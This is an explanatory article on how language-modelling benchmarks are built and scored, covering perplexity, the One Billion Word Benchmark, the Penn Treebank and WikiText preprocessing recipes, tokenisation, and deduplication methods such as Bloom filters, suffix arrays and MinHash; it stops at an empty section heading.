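# How large language-modelling benchmarks are built: deduplication, vocabulary cutoffs and held-out splits

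## What a language-modelling benchmark measures

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that could come next in a text. A language-modelling benchmark is a fixed body of text, prepared in a fixed way, for testing how good those probabilities are. Researchers train a model on one part of the text, run it on another part not used in training, and record the probability it gave to each actual next word. They summarise the results as one number, usually perplexity, where lower means better prediction.

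Engineers working on speech recognition and machine translation used perplexity long before chatbots existed. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that AI developers should also use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. But two perplexities can differ because of how the text was prepared, which readers can't determine from the scores alone. For example, one team may have deleted repeated sentences while the other kept them, or one may have replaced rare words with a placeholder that is easy to guess.

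### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, suggest that "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" is likely to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", but not by "refrigerator". A language model quantifies such expectations by distributing a total probability of 1 over all the words in its vocabulary at every position in the text. The probability of a whole sentence or book is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the actual words, each conditional on the words before it.

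A language model's probabilities help when the input is ambiguous. "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish" sound much the same, and a speech recogniser needs a way to pick the first. *A Billion Words* (Orr and Chelba, 2014) describes a similar case on phone keyboards, where the input patterns for "Yankees" and "takes" look alike, but "Yankees" is far more probable after "New York".

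The simplest language models are built by counting runs of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. To estimate how likely "blue" is after some four words, it divides the number of times those four words are followed by "blue" in the training text by the number of times the four words occur there. Most acceptable runs of five words never occur in any given training text, however large, so the model also needs smoothing, a correction that moves a little probability from runs that occur in the training text to runs that don't. Without smoothing, a single new run would give the whole test text a probability of zero, and the perplexity would be undefined.

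Neural networks replace the counting with a learned function and can draw on much longer stretches of text. They still output a probability for every possible next unit, but the unit today is usually a token, which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a single character. Developers train large language models on exactly this task and then train them further to be useful assistants. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, another name for the same kind of score, reflects the first stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two assistants built on the same predictor would therefore share a pretraining loss but could differ a great deal in what they can do.

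The direct way to compare two language models for speech recognition is to run the recogniser with each and count the errors in the transcripts. Jurafsky and Martin call this the best way to evaluate a model, but say it is often very expensive. Orr and Chelba add that in a system with many interacting parts, it is hard to tell which part caused an error. Perplexity avoids both problems by testing the language model alone. An improvement in perplexity usually goes along with an improvement in the task, but does not guarantee one.

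### Why the text must be unseen

A program that stored its training text could predict every next word of that text with probability 1, which would be a perfect score, but it would be useless on any other text. Real models also memorize their training text to some degree. Jurafsky and Martin trained a 4-gram model on the works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words, and one of the sentences it generated at random was "It cannot be but so", a line from *King John*. The works contain only six continuations of "It cannot be", so after producing those three words the model could do little but copy. If the model were tested on the same works, this copying would raise its score.

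Researchers therefore keep some text out of training. They split this held-out data into a validation set and a test set, which must be kept separate. The model learns its counts or network weights from the training set. Its developers then compare scores on the validation set (which Jurafsky and Martin call the development set) to choose, for example, how many preceding words to use, how much smoothing to apply or how large to make the network. After making these choices, they use the test set to compute the score they will report.

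Model variants should be compared on a third portion of the text, the development set, rather than on the test set. If a team tries fifty variants on the test set and reports the best, that variant will have won partly because it suits those particular sentences. Its score will look a little better than it would on fresh text, even though no test sentence has entered the training data. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise running the test once, or very few times. They also want the test set to be large enough to reveal a real difference between two models, but the model cannot learn from any sentence set aside for testing. This trade-off is mild when there are a billion words to divide and matters more when there are only a million.

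This assumes that the portions are separate. If a test sentence also appears in the training data, the model assigns it an artificially high probability and the perplexity is too low.

### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits

Take a test text of N words, and let p be the probability the model gave to each word in light of the words before it. The cross-entropy, which machine-learning researchers also call the loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of p:

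H = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The logarithm turns a product of many tiny numbers into a sum that a computer can handle. With natural logarithms, as here, H comes out in units called nats. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy:

perplexity = e^H (with H in nats) = 2^H (with H in bits)

Multiplying all the probabilities together and taking the N-th root of one over the product gives the same score. The root makes scores comparable across texts of different lengths, because the probability of a text shrinks as the text gets longer.

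Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives the sentence's four words the following probabilities, invented here to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Word | Probability | Cost in nats | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 |
| really | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| like | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
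| chocolate | 1/128 | 4.852 | 7 |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 11.090 | 16 |

The cross-entropy is 16 bits divided by 4 words, or 4 bits per word (2.773 nats). The perplexity is 2⁴ = 16, which is also the fourth root of 65,536. A model that spread its probability evenly over 16 words, including the correct one, at every position would get the same score, so perplexity can be read as an effective number of choices. It is an average, and in this example "chocolate" accounts for 7 of the 16 bits. Doubling the probability of "chocolate" to 1/64, with the other three words unchanged, would reduce the total to 15 bits and the perplexity to about 13.5.

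Changing which symbols are counted can lower the original model's perplexity without improving the model. Most benchmarks mark the end of each sentence with a special symbol and require the model to predict it. If the model gives that symbol a probability of 1/2, the total is 17 bits over five predictions, or 3.4 bits each, and the perplexity drops from 16 to about 10.6. Jurafsky and Martin count the end marker but not the marker that opens the next sentence, because the second almost always follows the first and counting such an easy prediction would lower the average without reflecting a better model.

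If a model gives a word probability p, a suitable compression program can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. The total number of bits for a text is therefore roughly its compressed size, which is why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing. Dividing that total by the length of the original text in bytes gives bits per byte, which matters when models divide text into different units.

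### The One Billion Word Benchmark

By the early 2010s researchers had agreed on the formula but not on which text to use. When Google announced its corpus, Orr and Chelba wrote that people reported results on a set of their own choosing, and that others found these results very hard to reproduce because there was no standard for preprocessing. The best-known common test, the Penn Treebank, was about a thousand times smaller than the corpus Google released. A method that did best on a million words might lose its advantage, or become too slow to run, on the amounts of text that speech recognition and translation systems already used.

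Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, offered a free corpus of nearly a billion words of English with a standard division into training and held-out text. They chose a size large enough to be relevant to industry but small enough for almost any researcher to use. Researchers with slow methods could train on the first of the corpus's hundred parts, about 10 million words, or the first ten, about 100 million.

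The 1 Billion Word benchmark was built from news text that the organisers of a 2011 machine-translation workshop had already put online. The project's web page, *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark*, supplies the Bash and Perl scripts that turn this text into the finished corpus, so anyone can repeat the preparation or see exactly what it did.

*1-billion-word-language-modeling-benchmark* (2013), the original project page, lists four n-gram baselines for which the team took the less usual step of releasing the log-probability of every word in ten held-out sets, as well as the overall scores. These per-word figures let a researcher see what a total doesn't show, such as whether a new model gains on names, on common verbs or at the ends of sentences. The researcher can also check that both evaluations counted the same words, and test how well the new model combines with an old one without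 retraining the old one.

The paper reports its own results for old and new methods. The bit values in this selection are the base-2 logarithms of the perplexities.

| Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram, pruned | 243.2 | 7.93 |
| Katz 5-gram, pruned | 127.5 | 6.99 |
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 87.9 | 6.46 |
| Katz 5-gram | 79.9 | 6.32 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 67.6 | 6.08 |
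| Largest recurrent network | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| All models combined | 43.8 | 5.45 |

Kneser-Ney smoothing gives a lower perplexity than Katz smoothing when the model keeps all 1.1 billion of its n-grams, but a much higher one when the model keeps only 15 million to save memory, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the size of the model. Stupid Backoff takes less computation, but its outputs do not add up to 1, so Chelba and colleagues had to rescale them over the whole vocabulary before they could compute a meaningful perplexity. The recurrent network, a neural network that reads the text word by word and carries a summary forward, ran alongside a second model that used short word sequences. Training took ten days on 24 processors.

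For the last row, the team took a weighted average of the models' probabilities and tuned the weights on held-out data, a typical use of a validation set. A model's own score is evidently a poor guide to what it adds to a mixture. The largest network received 0.61 of the weight, Stupid Backoff 0.20 and Kneser-Ney only 0.06, which surprised the researchers because Kneser-Ney had a much better perplexity than Stupid Backoff.

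A drop in perplexity from 67.6 to 43.8 is a 35% reduction, while the same improvement measured in bits per word, from 6.08 to 5.45, is a reduction of about 10%. Chelba and colleagues gave both percentages, and both are correct. They differ because perplexity is exponential in bits. Saving 0.63 bits per word always multiplies perplexity by about 0.65, but the percentage saved in bits depends on the starting point. Here, the saving would shrink a million words of compressed text by some 78 kilobytes, out of about 760. If the baseline had been 3 bits per word, the same saving would have been 21% in bits and still 35% in perplexity. Because perplexity makes progress look larger, a claim of "a 35% improvement" needs to specify the scale.

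Perplexity on the corpus fell quickly after 2013. In *Exploring the limits of language modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues reduced the best single-model result from 51.3 to 30.0 and the best result for a combination of models from 41.0 to 23.7. Researchers still use the corpus, now often called LM1B, and *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as "a standard dataset for language modeling".

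### A score belongs to a model and a text

Chelba and colleagues turned the downloaded text into a benchmark in seven steps. They selected the English news text, normalised its punctuation and divided it into words, removed duplicate sentences, fixed a vocabulary, replaced every word outside it with a single unknown token (UNK), shuffled the sentences, and split them into training and held-out portions. A different decision at any step would have changed the baseline results, even with the same models and the same news text.

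Perplexity is, in Jurafsky and Martin's words, "a function of both the text and the language model". They compare three models on the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. A model that ignores context has a perplexity of 962, one that uses the preceding word has 170, and one that uses the two preceding words has 109. Because the text is the same, these differences come from the models, and benchmarks exist to make this kind of comparison possible.

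The same model can also score very differently on different texts. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) reports results for a conventional next-word model trained on web pages and tested on other texts without further training. That model's perplexity is 25.75 on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and 51.25 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. The choice of text can even change which of two models scores better. The paper's new model, which fills in masked words over several passes, appears much worse than the conventional one on WikiText, at 36.70, but is better on the One Billion Word Benchmark, at 48.57. The new model's figures are upper bounds on its true perplexity, so its lead on the One Billion Word Benchmark is secure, and its deficit on WikiText may be smaller than it looks.

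In *PALOMA*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object on similar grounds to reporting a single perplexity for undivided held-out text. Such text mixes many kinds of language, and a good average on one mixture may not carry over to a different one.

Results reported under the same benchmark name may also come from different text. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a perplexity on the One Billion Word Benchmark of 22.83 for a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's large models, and 22.36 for the paper's own model. Neither figure is comparable with the 23.7 from 2016, because the newer experiments use a tokeniser, a procedure for dividing text into units, that puts everything in lower case and breaks rarer words into fragments. They therefore average over different units of a different text. Jurafsky and Martin's rule is that two perplexities are comparable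 only if the models have identical vocabularies.

Other widely used test texts differ from the 2013 corpus in source as well as in preparation. The portion of the Penn Treebank (1993) that language modellers use comes from the *Wall Street Journal*. WikiText (2016) comes from Wikipedia, C4 (2019) from a general crawl of the web, and The Pile (2020) from a mixture that includes academic papers, books and computer code. Paloma (2023) gathers held-out text from many existing collections. The AI laboratories also have private sets. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI computed the scores it published in November 2026 on a fixed held-out set from its own codebase. Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models the following month. Mowshowitz (2026) supports publishing such figures in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As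 Measure of Intelligence*, but warns that scores vary with the tokeniser and data set, and would be content at first with comparisons within one developer's family of models.

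## Cleaning the text and dividing it into words

The newspaper articles and encyclopedia entries collected for a benchmark contain menus, formatting codes, several kinds of apostrophe, and commas attached to the words before them. Before the benchmark's builders can count words or remove duplicates, they have to turn this material into a plain sequence of units. They choose the sources, extract the text, decide which characters to treat as the same and whether to keep capitals and numbers, and set rules for where a word ends. These decisions determine what a model has to predict, and some are irreversible.

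### Sources and extraction

The One Billion Word Benchmark started from text that others had already extracted. The web page of the workshop that released the text, WMT's *EMNLP 2011 Sixth Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2011), lists three kinds of English: proceedings of the European Parliament, news commentary and general news. Chelba and colleagues write that they took all of it, but *1 Billion Word Language Model Benchmark* names only the general news. The parliamentary and commentary text came to about 47 million words per language, under 2% of the 2.9 billion words the team started with, so the discrepancy hardly affects an average score. But anyone who rebuilt the corpus from a description instead of running the project's scripts would get different text depending on which description they followed.

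WikiText needed more work, because Wikipedia stores its articles in a markup language. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) used only the 28,595 articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good or Featured, meaning reviewers considered them well written, accurate, broad, neutral and stable. The markup relies heavily on macros, short commands that produce text such as dates and unit conversions, so they fetched the text through Wikipedia's interface for programs. They then removed sections that were mostly lists, deleted stray Edit buttons, and replaced each mathematical formula with the same symbol, so a model tested on WikiText has to predict that a formula comes next but not what it is.

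Ordinary web pages have no editors' ratings to select by. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) relied on Reddit's users instead to build WebText, the training set for OpenAI's GPT-2. They collected the pages behind Reddit links with at least three karma (a score based on users' votes) and used two programs to separate each article from the rest of its page. This produced about 8 million documents with their original spelling and punctuation.

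### Making punctuation uniform

An apostrophe can appear in a corpus as a straight mark, a curly mark or an accent typed by mistake. A program that compares characters treats "don't" with a straight apostrophe and "don’t" with a curly one as different words. If the builders left both in, the word's count would be split between them, and a model would have to predict which apostrophe each newspaper used.

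WMT distributed scripts for cleaning its text, and Chelba and colleagues extended them to cover more Unicode variants of common punctuation. WMT's 2012 punctuation script, archived by the Apache Software Foundation, straightens curly quotation marks, turns en dashes into hyphens, writes the single-character ellipsis as three full stops and replaces non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones. In English text it also moves a comma or full stop from just after a closing quotation mark to just before it, which changes British punctuation to American. Most of these changes remove distinctions that few readers would miss, but because of the last one, tests on the cleaned text can't measure whether a model has learned the British convention.

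### Separating words from punctuation

Written English has spaces between words but usually none between a word and the punctuation after it. A program that split text only at spaces would treat "shares", "shares," and "shares." as three different words. A word tokeniser inserts a space between the word and the punctuation.

Full stops are awkward to separate from words because they also mark abbreviations. Koehn and Schroeder's *Europarl v3 Preprocessing Tools* uses a list of abbreviations that keep their full stop, such as "Mr." and "Ms.". Some entries apply only before a number, so "No." stays whole in "Article No. 24" but is split into a word and a full stop in "No. It is not true."

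Tokenisers commonly split contractions in one of two ways. The Penn Treebank's style divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", whereas Moses, an open-source translation toolkit whose tokeniser derives from Koehn's code, produces "don" and "'t". The script in Schroeder's *Sample Tokenizer* does either, depending on one switch. The choice affects which token is harder for a model to predict. "n't" is hard to predict after "do" because many other words could follow. "'t" is almost certain after "don", but the model has already had to predict "don" instead of "do".

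Two teams could both report using the same tokeniser and still test their models on different strings, because the output depends on the settings. *Source code for nltk.tokenize.moses* (Wang, Schroeder and Bojar), a Python version of the Moses tokeniser, has an option that splits hyphenated words and marks the join, so that "foo-bar" becomes "foo @-@ bar". Another option, on by default, writes each apostrophe as a six-character web code.

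### The Penn Treebank recipe

The Penn Treebank text that language modellers use is much further from ordinary English. According to the WikiText paper, all words are in lower case, numbers are replaced with the letter N, line breaks are replaced with an end marker and all other punctuation is removed. However, samples in the same paper still contain "mr.", "do n't" and dollar signs.

Merity and colleagues, like many others, credit this preparation to *Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010). But that paper reports no Penn Treebank experiment, and most of the steps are older. *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* (Roark, 2001) describes a version that Ciprian Chelba and Frederick Jelinek had used in 1998. They removed punctuation, replaced every number with N and limited the vocabulary to 10,000 words. Their training text had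 929,564 words, and the version in use today has 929,590. Roark's list of changes does not mention lower-casing, so that step may have come later.

Chelba and Jelinek wanted text that was more "speech-like", in Roark's phrase. This made sense for speech recognition, since listeners don't hear capitals or commas. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2018), a thesis from 2000, includes a sample transcript that reads "UP UPSTATE NEW YORK SOMEWHERE UH OVER OVER HUGE AREAS". A language model's ability to predict commas doesn't help a recogniser produce transcripts like this.

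The recipe produced artificial text, but it stayed in use after its original purpose had passed because so many people had adopted it. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, report that many researchers had used the corpus with exactly the same training, development and test data and vocabulary, which they call "quite rare in the language modeling field". This let them compare more than a dozen methods directly, including several that other groups had run.

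### One sentence through three recipes

The table applies the three recipes to an invented sentence. It shows the text before any vocabulary cutoff and leaves out end markers. The WikiText paper mentions normalisation without listing the substitutions, so the last row assumes that this normalisation straightened quotation marks, as WMT's script did.

| Version | Text | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Original, split at spaces | “We didn’t sell 12,500 shares,” Mr. Baker said in May. | 10 |
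| Penn Treebank | we did n't sell N shares mr. baker said in may | 11 |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | " We didn 't sell 12,500 shares , " Mr. Baker said in May . | 15 |
| WikiText | " We didn 't sell 12 @,@ 500 shares , " Mr. Baker said in May . | 17 |

The last two versions differ only in the number. WikiText uses a version of the Moses tokeniser adjusted to split large numbers. The @ signs around the comma mark it as part of a number, so a program can later rejoin "12 @,@ 500" without mistaking it for a list.

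This split loses no information, but it changes the score. Suppose a model's total log loss on the sentence is 75 bits in both the One Billion Word and WikiText versions, so it predicts both equally well. Over the 15 units of the One Billion Word version, the average is 5 bits per unit, or a perplexity of 32. Over the 17 units of the WikiText version, the average is about 4.41 bits, or a perplexity of about 21.

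### What the cleaning removes from the test

Lower-casing merges names with ordinary words. In the Penn Treebank version of the sentence, "baker" could be a surname or a trade, and "may" could be a month or a verb. Merity and colleagues found a real example in a company called Integrated. The word "integrated" occurs 41 times in the training text, but some of these are in phrases such as "integrated circuits", and a model has only the context to tell the two uses apart. Lower-cased text also can't be used to test whether a model capitalizes words correctly.

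Replacing numbers with N makes prediction easier because years, prices and percentages all become the same word. A model that predicts a number after "sell" gets full credit whether the newspaper printed 12 or 12,500. The other two recipes keep the original figures. In the One Billion Word Benchmark, "12,500" is a single word that a model can predict only if the vocabulary includes it. In WikiText, a model can assemble a figure that did not appear in its training data from smaller pieces that did.

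Punctuation carries information about sentence structure. Roark's parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, found 85.2% of the correct phrases in the unmodified Treebank text. Without punctuation and with numbers replaced by N, it found 82.4% and considered about a third more possibilities per word. Roark attributes the drop to the missing punctuation, although the experiment changed the numbers at the same time.

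The effect of removing punctuation on perplexity is harder to predict, and Roark measured perplexity only on the fully prepared text. A model no longer has to predict where writers put their commas, which lowers its loss, but it also can't use the commas to predict the words that follow. The end of the sentence becomes harder to predict too. The end marker is almost certain after a full stop, but in the Penn Treebank version a model must predict it from words alone, such as "said in may".

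Cleaning can also hide differences between models. Merity and colleagues built a network that can copy a word from the recent text instead of producing it from a fixed vocabulary, which helps with names that recur in an article. On the Penn Treebank, this reduced perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9, or 0.19 bits per word. On the smaller edition of WikiText, which keeps capitals, numbers and more rare words, it reduced perplexity from 100.9 to 80.8, or 0.32 bits per word. The two corpora also differ in subject and size, so the larger gain can't be attributed entirely to cleaning. But a method for predicting names has fewer chances to help when most rare names are missing from the text.

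One version of the Penn Treebank is meant for models that predict one character at a time. Such models can spell any word, so they don't need a placeholder for rare ones. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018) point out in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* that this version still has the same 10,000 words as the word-level one, with `<unk>` in place of the rest. Angle brackets occur nowhere else in the corpus, so a good model that has read the opening bracket can predict the next four characters, `unk>`, with near certainty.

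The same paper compares this corpus with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia file with all its markup left in. The Treebank version has 51 distinct characters and enwik8 has 205. A QRNN, a fast type of network, did slightly better than an earlier design on the Treebank text, at 1.187 bits per character against 1.190, but worse on enwik8, at 1.336 against 1.290. Merity and colleagues suggest that the more complex character sequences of unprocessed text may have exposed a weakness in the QRNN. The tests also differed in other ways, since enwik8 provides 18 times as much training text and the QRNN used on the Treebank was nearly twice the size of the earlier design.

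### Undoing the tokenisation

The odd formatting did little harm as long as researchers trained and tested on the same benchmark. A model trained on a million words of Penn Treebank text learns that commas never appear and that N stands for a number. Radford and colleagues, however, tested GPT-2 on existing benchmarks without training it on any of them. GPT-2 had learned from web pages in which commas touch the preceding word, and the unknown token occurred only 26 times in its 40 billion bytes of training text.

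The team therefore wrote de-tokenisers, programs that turn a string such as "didn 't sell" back into "didn't sell" before it is given to GPT-2. These programs are invertible, meaning that no two benchmark texts can produce the same natural text, so the probability GPT-2 gives to the natural text can serve as its probability for the benchmark text. To calculate per-word perplexity, the team divided the total negative log-probability by the number of words in the benchmark version, rather than by the number of GPT-2 tokens.

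Only this direction has to be lossless, since the original tokenisation may already have discarded information. In an example in the code by Wang and colleagues, a pair of square brackets with a space between them loses the space in the round trip, because the tokeniser produces the same two units with or without it.

Using the de-tokenisers to remove stray spaces from the test text lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, though Radford and colleagues do not break the gain down by benchmark. The gain was roughly as large as that from doubling the model from 762 million to 1.5 billion parameters, which lowered perplexity by 4.6 points on the Penn Treebank and 2.4 on the One Billion Word Benchmark.

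A de-tokeniser can't restore capitals, figures or rare words that the benchmark's builders deleted. GPT-2's final perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 35.76, well below the previous best of 46.54, but it still includes the loss from predicting N and the unknown token where a web page would have a real number or name. GPT-2 did much worse than earlier systems on the One Billion Word Benchmark, with a perplexity of 42.16 against 21.8. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the corpus's large training set, which the earlier systems had learned from, and to its shuffled sentences.

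Some researchers remove information that a benchmark's builders kept. Chelba and colleagues did not lower-case their corpus, but *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* uses a lower-cased version, which merges "May" and "may".

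## Removing duplicate text

Deleting repeated sentences changed the One Billion Word Benchmark more than any other step in its preparation. Chelba and colleagues cut the text from about 2.9 billion words to 829,250,940 (counting the markers at the start and end of each sentence), so extra copies had made up about 71% of it.

*LIMSI @ WMT11*, by Allauzen, Bonneau-Maynard and colleagues, describes a French laboratory's entry in the 2011 translation task. It reports that removing duplicates can shrink the monolingual news data by a factor of 3 or 4, depending on the language and year. The benchmark, which uses text from the same workshop, shrank by a factor of 3.5.

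Chelba and colleagues list duplicate removal after normalising punctuation and separating words, but the file names in Google's *README.corpus_generation_checkpoints* (2013) suggest a different order. One intermediate file has "sorted" in its name and the next has "sorted.tokenized", and sorting is a common way to bring identical lines together. If the scripts deleted duplicates when they sorted the lines, two copies of a sentence that differed only in their apostrophes would both have survived, and the later normalisation would have made them identical.

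### Why news text repeats itself

The benchmark's source, News Crawl, consists of article text from various online news publications, according to WMT's *translation task* (2018). Many publications print the same stories from agencies such as the Associated Press. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) identified two copies of one such story in the finished benchmark. One begins "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" and the other "(AP) - New York officials say", but they are otherwise identical.

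Crawlers, the programs that download web pages, add more copies when they revisit a site and download the same article again. *RefinedGAW* (2026) measures this in an archive of German academic websites. In the February 2013 crawl, 92.4% of the tokens from ordinary web pages came from texts new to the archive. By June 2025, the share was 40.5%, and for PDF files it was only 8.3%. News articles may change even less after publication. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state-media articles from many crawls. Keeping only the latest version from each web address reduced the English part from 79 million articles to 21 million.

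The amount of repetition also varies from one country's press to another's. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), the same procedure removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian web corpus and 0.9% of those in a Russian collection gathered by the same crawler. The paper attributes the difference to the Armenian news sites.

### One count for each sentence

Removing duplicates changes what the benchmark measures, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the corpus contains distinct sentences numbered i, each with n_i words, printed c_i times, and costing a model L_i bits. The cross-entropy on the text as printed is

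H = (Σ c_i L_i) / (Σ c_i n_i)

and on the deduplicated text it is

H = (Σ L_i) / (Σ n_i)

In an invented example, a text contains a ten-word copyright notice nine times and a ten-word sentence from a court report once. The model encodes the notice in 20 bits each time and the court report sentence in 80 bits. The full text takes 260 bits for 100 words, or 2.6 bits per word, which is a perplexity of about 6. With only one copy of each sentence, the text takes 100 bits for 20 words, or 5 bits per word, and the perplexity is 32.

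The deduplicated score better indicates how well a model predicts sentences that were not in its training data. The score with duplicates included is closer to the average number of bits per word needed to compress everything the newspapers published. Both are valid, but a team that kept the duplicates would report a much lower perplexity on nominally the same news text.

Deduplication also changes the model, because it removes copies from the training text too. An n-gram model trained on nine copies of the copyright notice gives the notice's words more probability than one trained on a single copy, leaving less for other continuations.

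### Exact hashing and Bloom filters

The finished benchmark has about 30 million sentences, which form about 450 trillion pairs, far too many to compare. Programs avoid most of these comparisons by using a hash function, which converts text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always produces the same number, and different texts almost never produce the same number if the numbers are long enough.

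*CORTEX* (2026) describes the procedure for a large web corpus. The program first normalises each document, for example by collapsing spaces and line breaks and deleting invisible characters. It then computes a 128-bit number, called a fingerprint, and divides it by B to get a remainder, which determines which of B buckets it goes into. Identical documents always land in the same bucket, so the program can search the buckets separately and still find every copy. It keeps the first copy in the original file order and drops the rest. With ten billion documents and an ideal hash function, the chance that any two different texts share a fingerprint is below one in a billion billion.

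A program can find exact duplicates by storing a fingerprint of every distinct text. A Bloom filter uses less memory because it stores only a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. For each incoming text, several hash functions each pick one position in the row. If any of those bits is still 0, the text is new, so the program keeps it and sets those bits to 1. If all of them are already 1, the program discards the text as a repeat. The filter never misses an exact copy, but it sometimes discards a new text because earlier texts happened to set the same bits. A full filter with 10 bits per text and 7 hash functions wrongly discards about 0.8% of new texts.

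*FLUX* (2026) applies one Bloom filter to two web crawls, checking n-grams instead of whole documents, and discards about 34% of the data. In its experiments with six error rates, from one in ten trillion to one in ten, lower rates take more memory and time, while rates that are too high cause the filter to delete unique text. According to the paper, a single filter for all 116 available crawls would not fit in memory.

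Both methods look for exact matches, so what counts as a duplicate depends on which text the builders choose to compare. The pipeline for RealNews, a collection of news articles from the web, put only the first 100 characters of each article into a Bloom filter. A wire story republished with a different dateline would pass as new, and two different articles with the same opening would count as copies.

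### Suffix arrays

Documents often share a passage without being copies of each other. Lee and colleagues find such passages with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are:

| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
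| 3 | nana |

Sorting puts repeated strings next to each other. The second and third rows both begin with "ana", so that string occurs at positions 4 and 2. To find all long repeats in a corpus, a program joins the documents into one sequence, builds the array, and scans it once for neighbours that share a long enough beginning. It then deletes the shared passage from one of the two documents and keeps the rest.

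Lee and colleagues chose a minimum match length of 50 tokens. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing, and the team found no false positives when it inspected matches of 25 tokens, so it doubled that length to be safe. Building the suffix array for the 350-gigabyte C4 corpus took less than 12 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and the array used 1.5 terabytes.

### MinHash

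Exact hashing and suffix arrays are not well suited to pages that differ every few words. C4, for example, contains flight advertisements that are identical except for the airports, the countries, one month and the number of weekly flights. Catching them requires a measure of partial similarity, usually the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct n-grams two documents share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined.

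A small difference lowers the similarity of short texts much more than that of long ones. Lee and colleagues use 5-grams, and one of their examples from the One Billion Word Benchmark is a pair of sentences that differ only in a comma after "I left for California in 1979". With punctuation as separate tokens, one sentence has 15 different 5-grams and the other has 16, and they share 11, so their similarity is 11/20, or 0.55. Two 500-word articles that differ in one word near the middle have a similarity of 0.98, because the change affects a much smaller share of their 5-grams. The paper lists the California pair among its near-duplicates even though 0.55 is far below its threshold of 0.8, so the program may have divided the text differently from the way the paper describes.

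MinHash estimates the Jaccard index without comparing the full lists of n-grams. A hash function assigns each 5-gram an effectively random number, and the program records only the smallest number in each document. Each distinct 5-gram across the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two recorded numbers match if and only if that 5-gram occurs in both documents, so the probability of a match equals the similarity s.

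The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into r buckets of b values each. It treats two documents as a possible match if all b values agree in at least one bucket. The probability follows in four steps:

- all b values in one bucket agree with probability s^b
- at least one value in that bucket differs with probability 1 − s^b
- every one of the r buckets has a difference with probability (1 − s^b)^r
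- at least one bucket agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used b = 20 and r = 450, which requires 9,000 hash functions. At a similarity of 0.7, the probability that a single bucket matches is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, but the probability that at least one of the 450 buckets matches is 0.30. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) used b = 8 and r = 14 for FineWeb, a large web corpus, which requires only 112 hash functions.

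| Similarity s | Match with b = 20, r = 450 | Match with b = 8, r = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using more hashes gives a sharper boundary. The setting with fewer hashes flags a fifth of the pairs with a similarity of 0.6 and misses 8% of those at 0.8, which Penedo and colleagues accept because it saves computing and storage. Swapping the number of buckets with the number of hashes per bucket would be a serious error. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes its setting as 20 buckets of 450 hashes, which would catch only about 20% of pairs with a similarity of 0.99. Penedo and colleagues give the setting as 450 buckets of 20 hashes.

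Lee and colleagues treat a match in one bucket only as a candidate duplicate and compute the pair's actual Jaccard index. If it is above 0.8, they also compute the pair's edit similarity. To do this, they divide the number of token changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, and subtract the result from 1. If the edit similarity is also above 0.8, they count the pair as duplicates. Penedo and colleagues skip these checks and treat every bucket match as a duplicate.

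Both teams then link the matches into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and B do not match. A chain of small differences can therefore lead a program to delete a document that is not very similar to the one it keeps.

### How many duplicates the benchmarks contained

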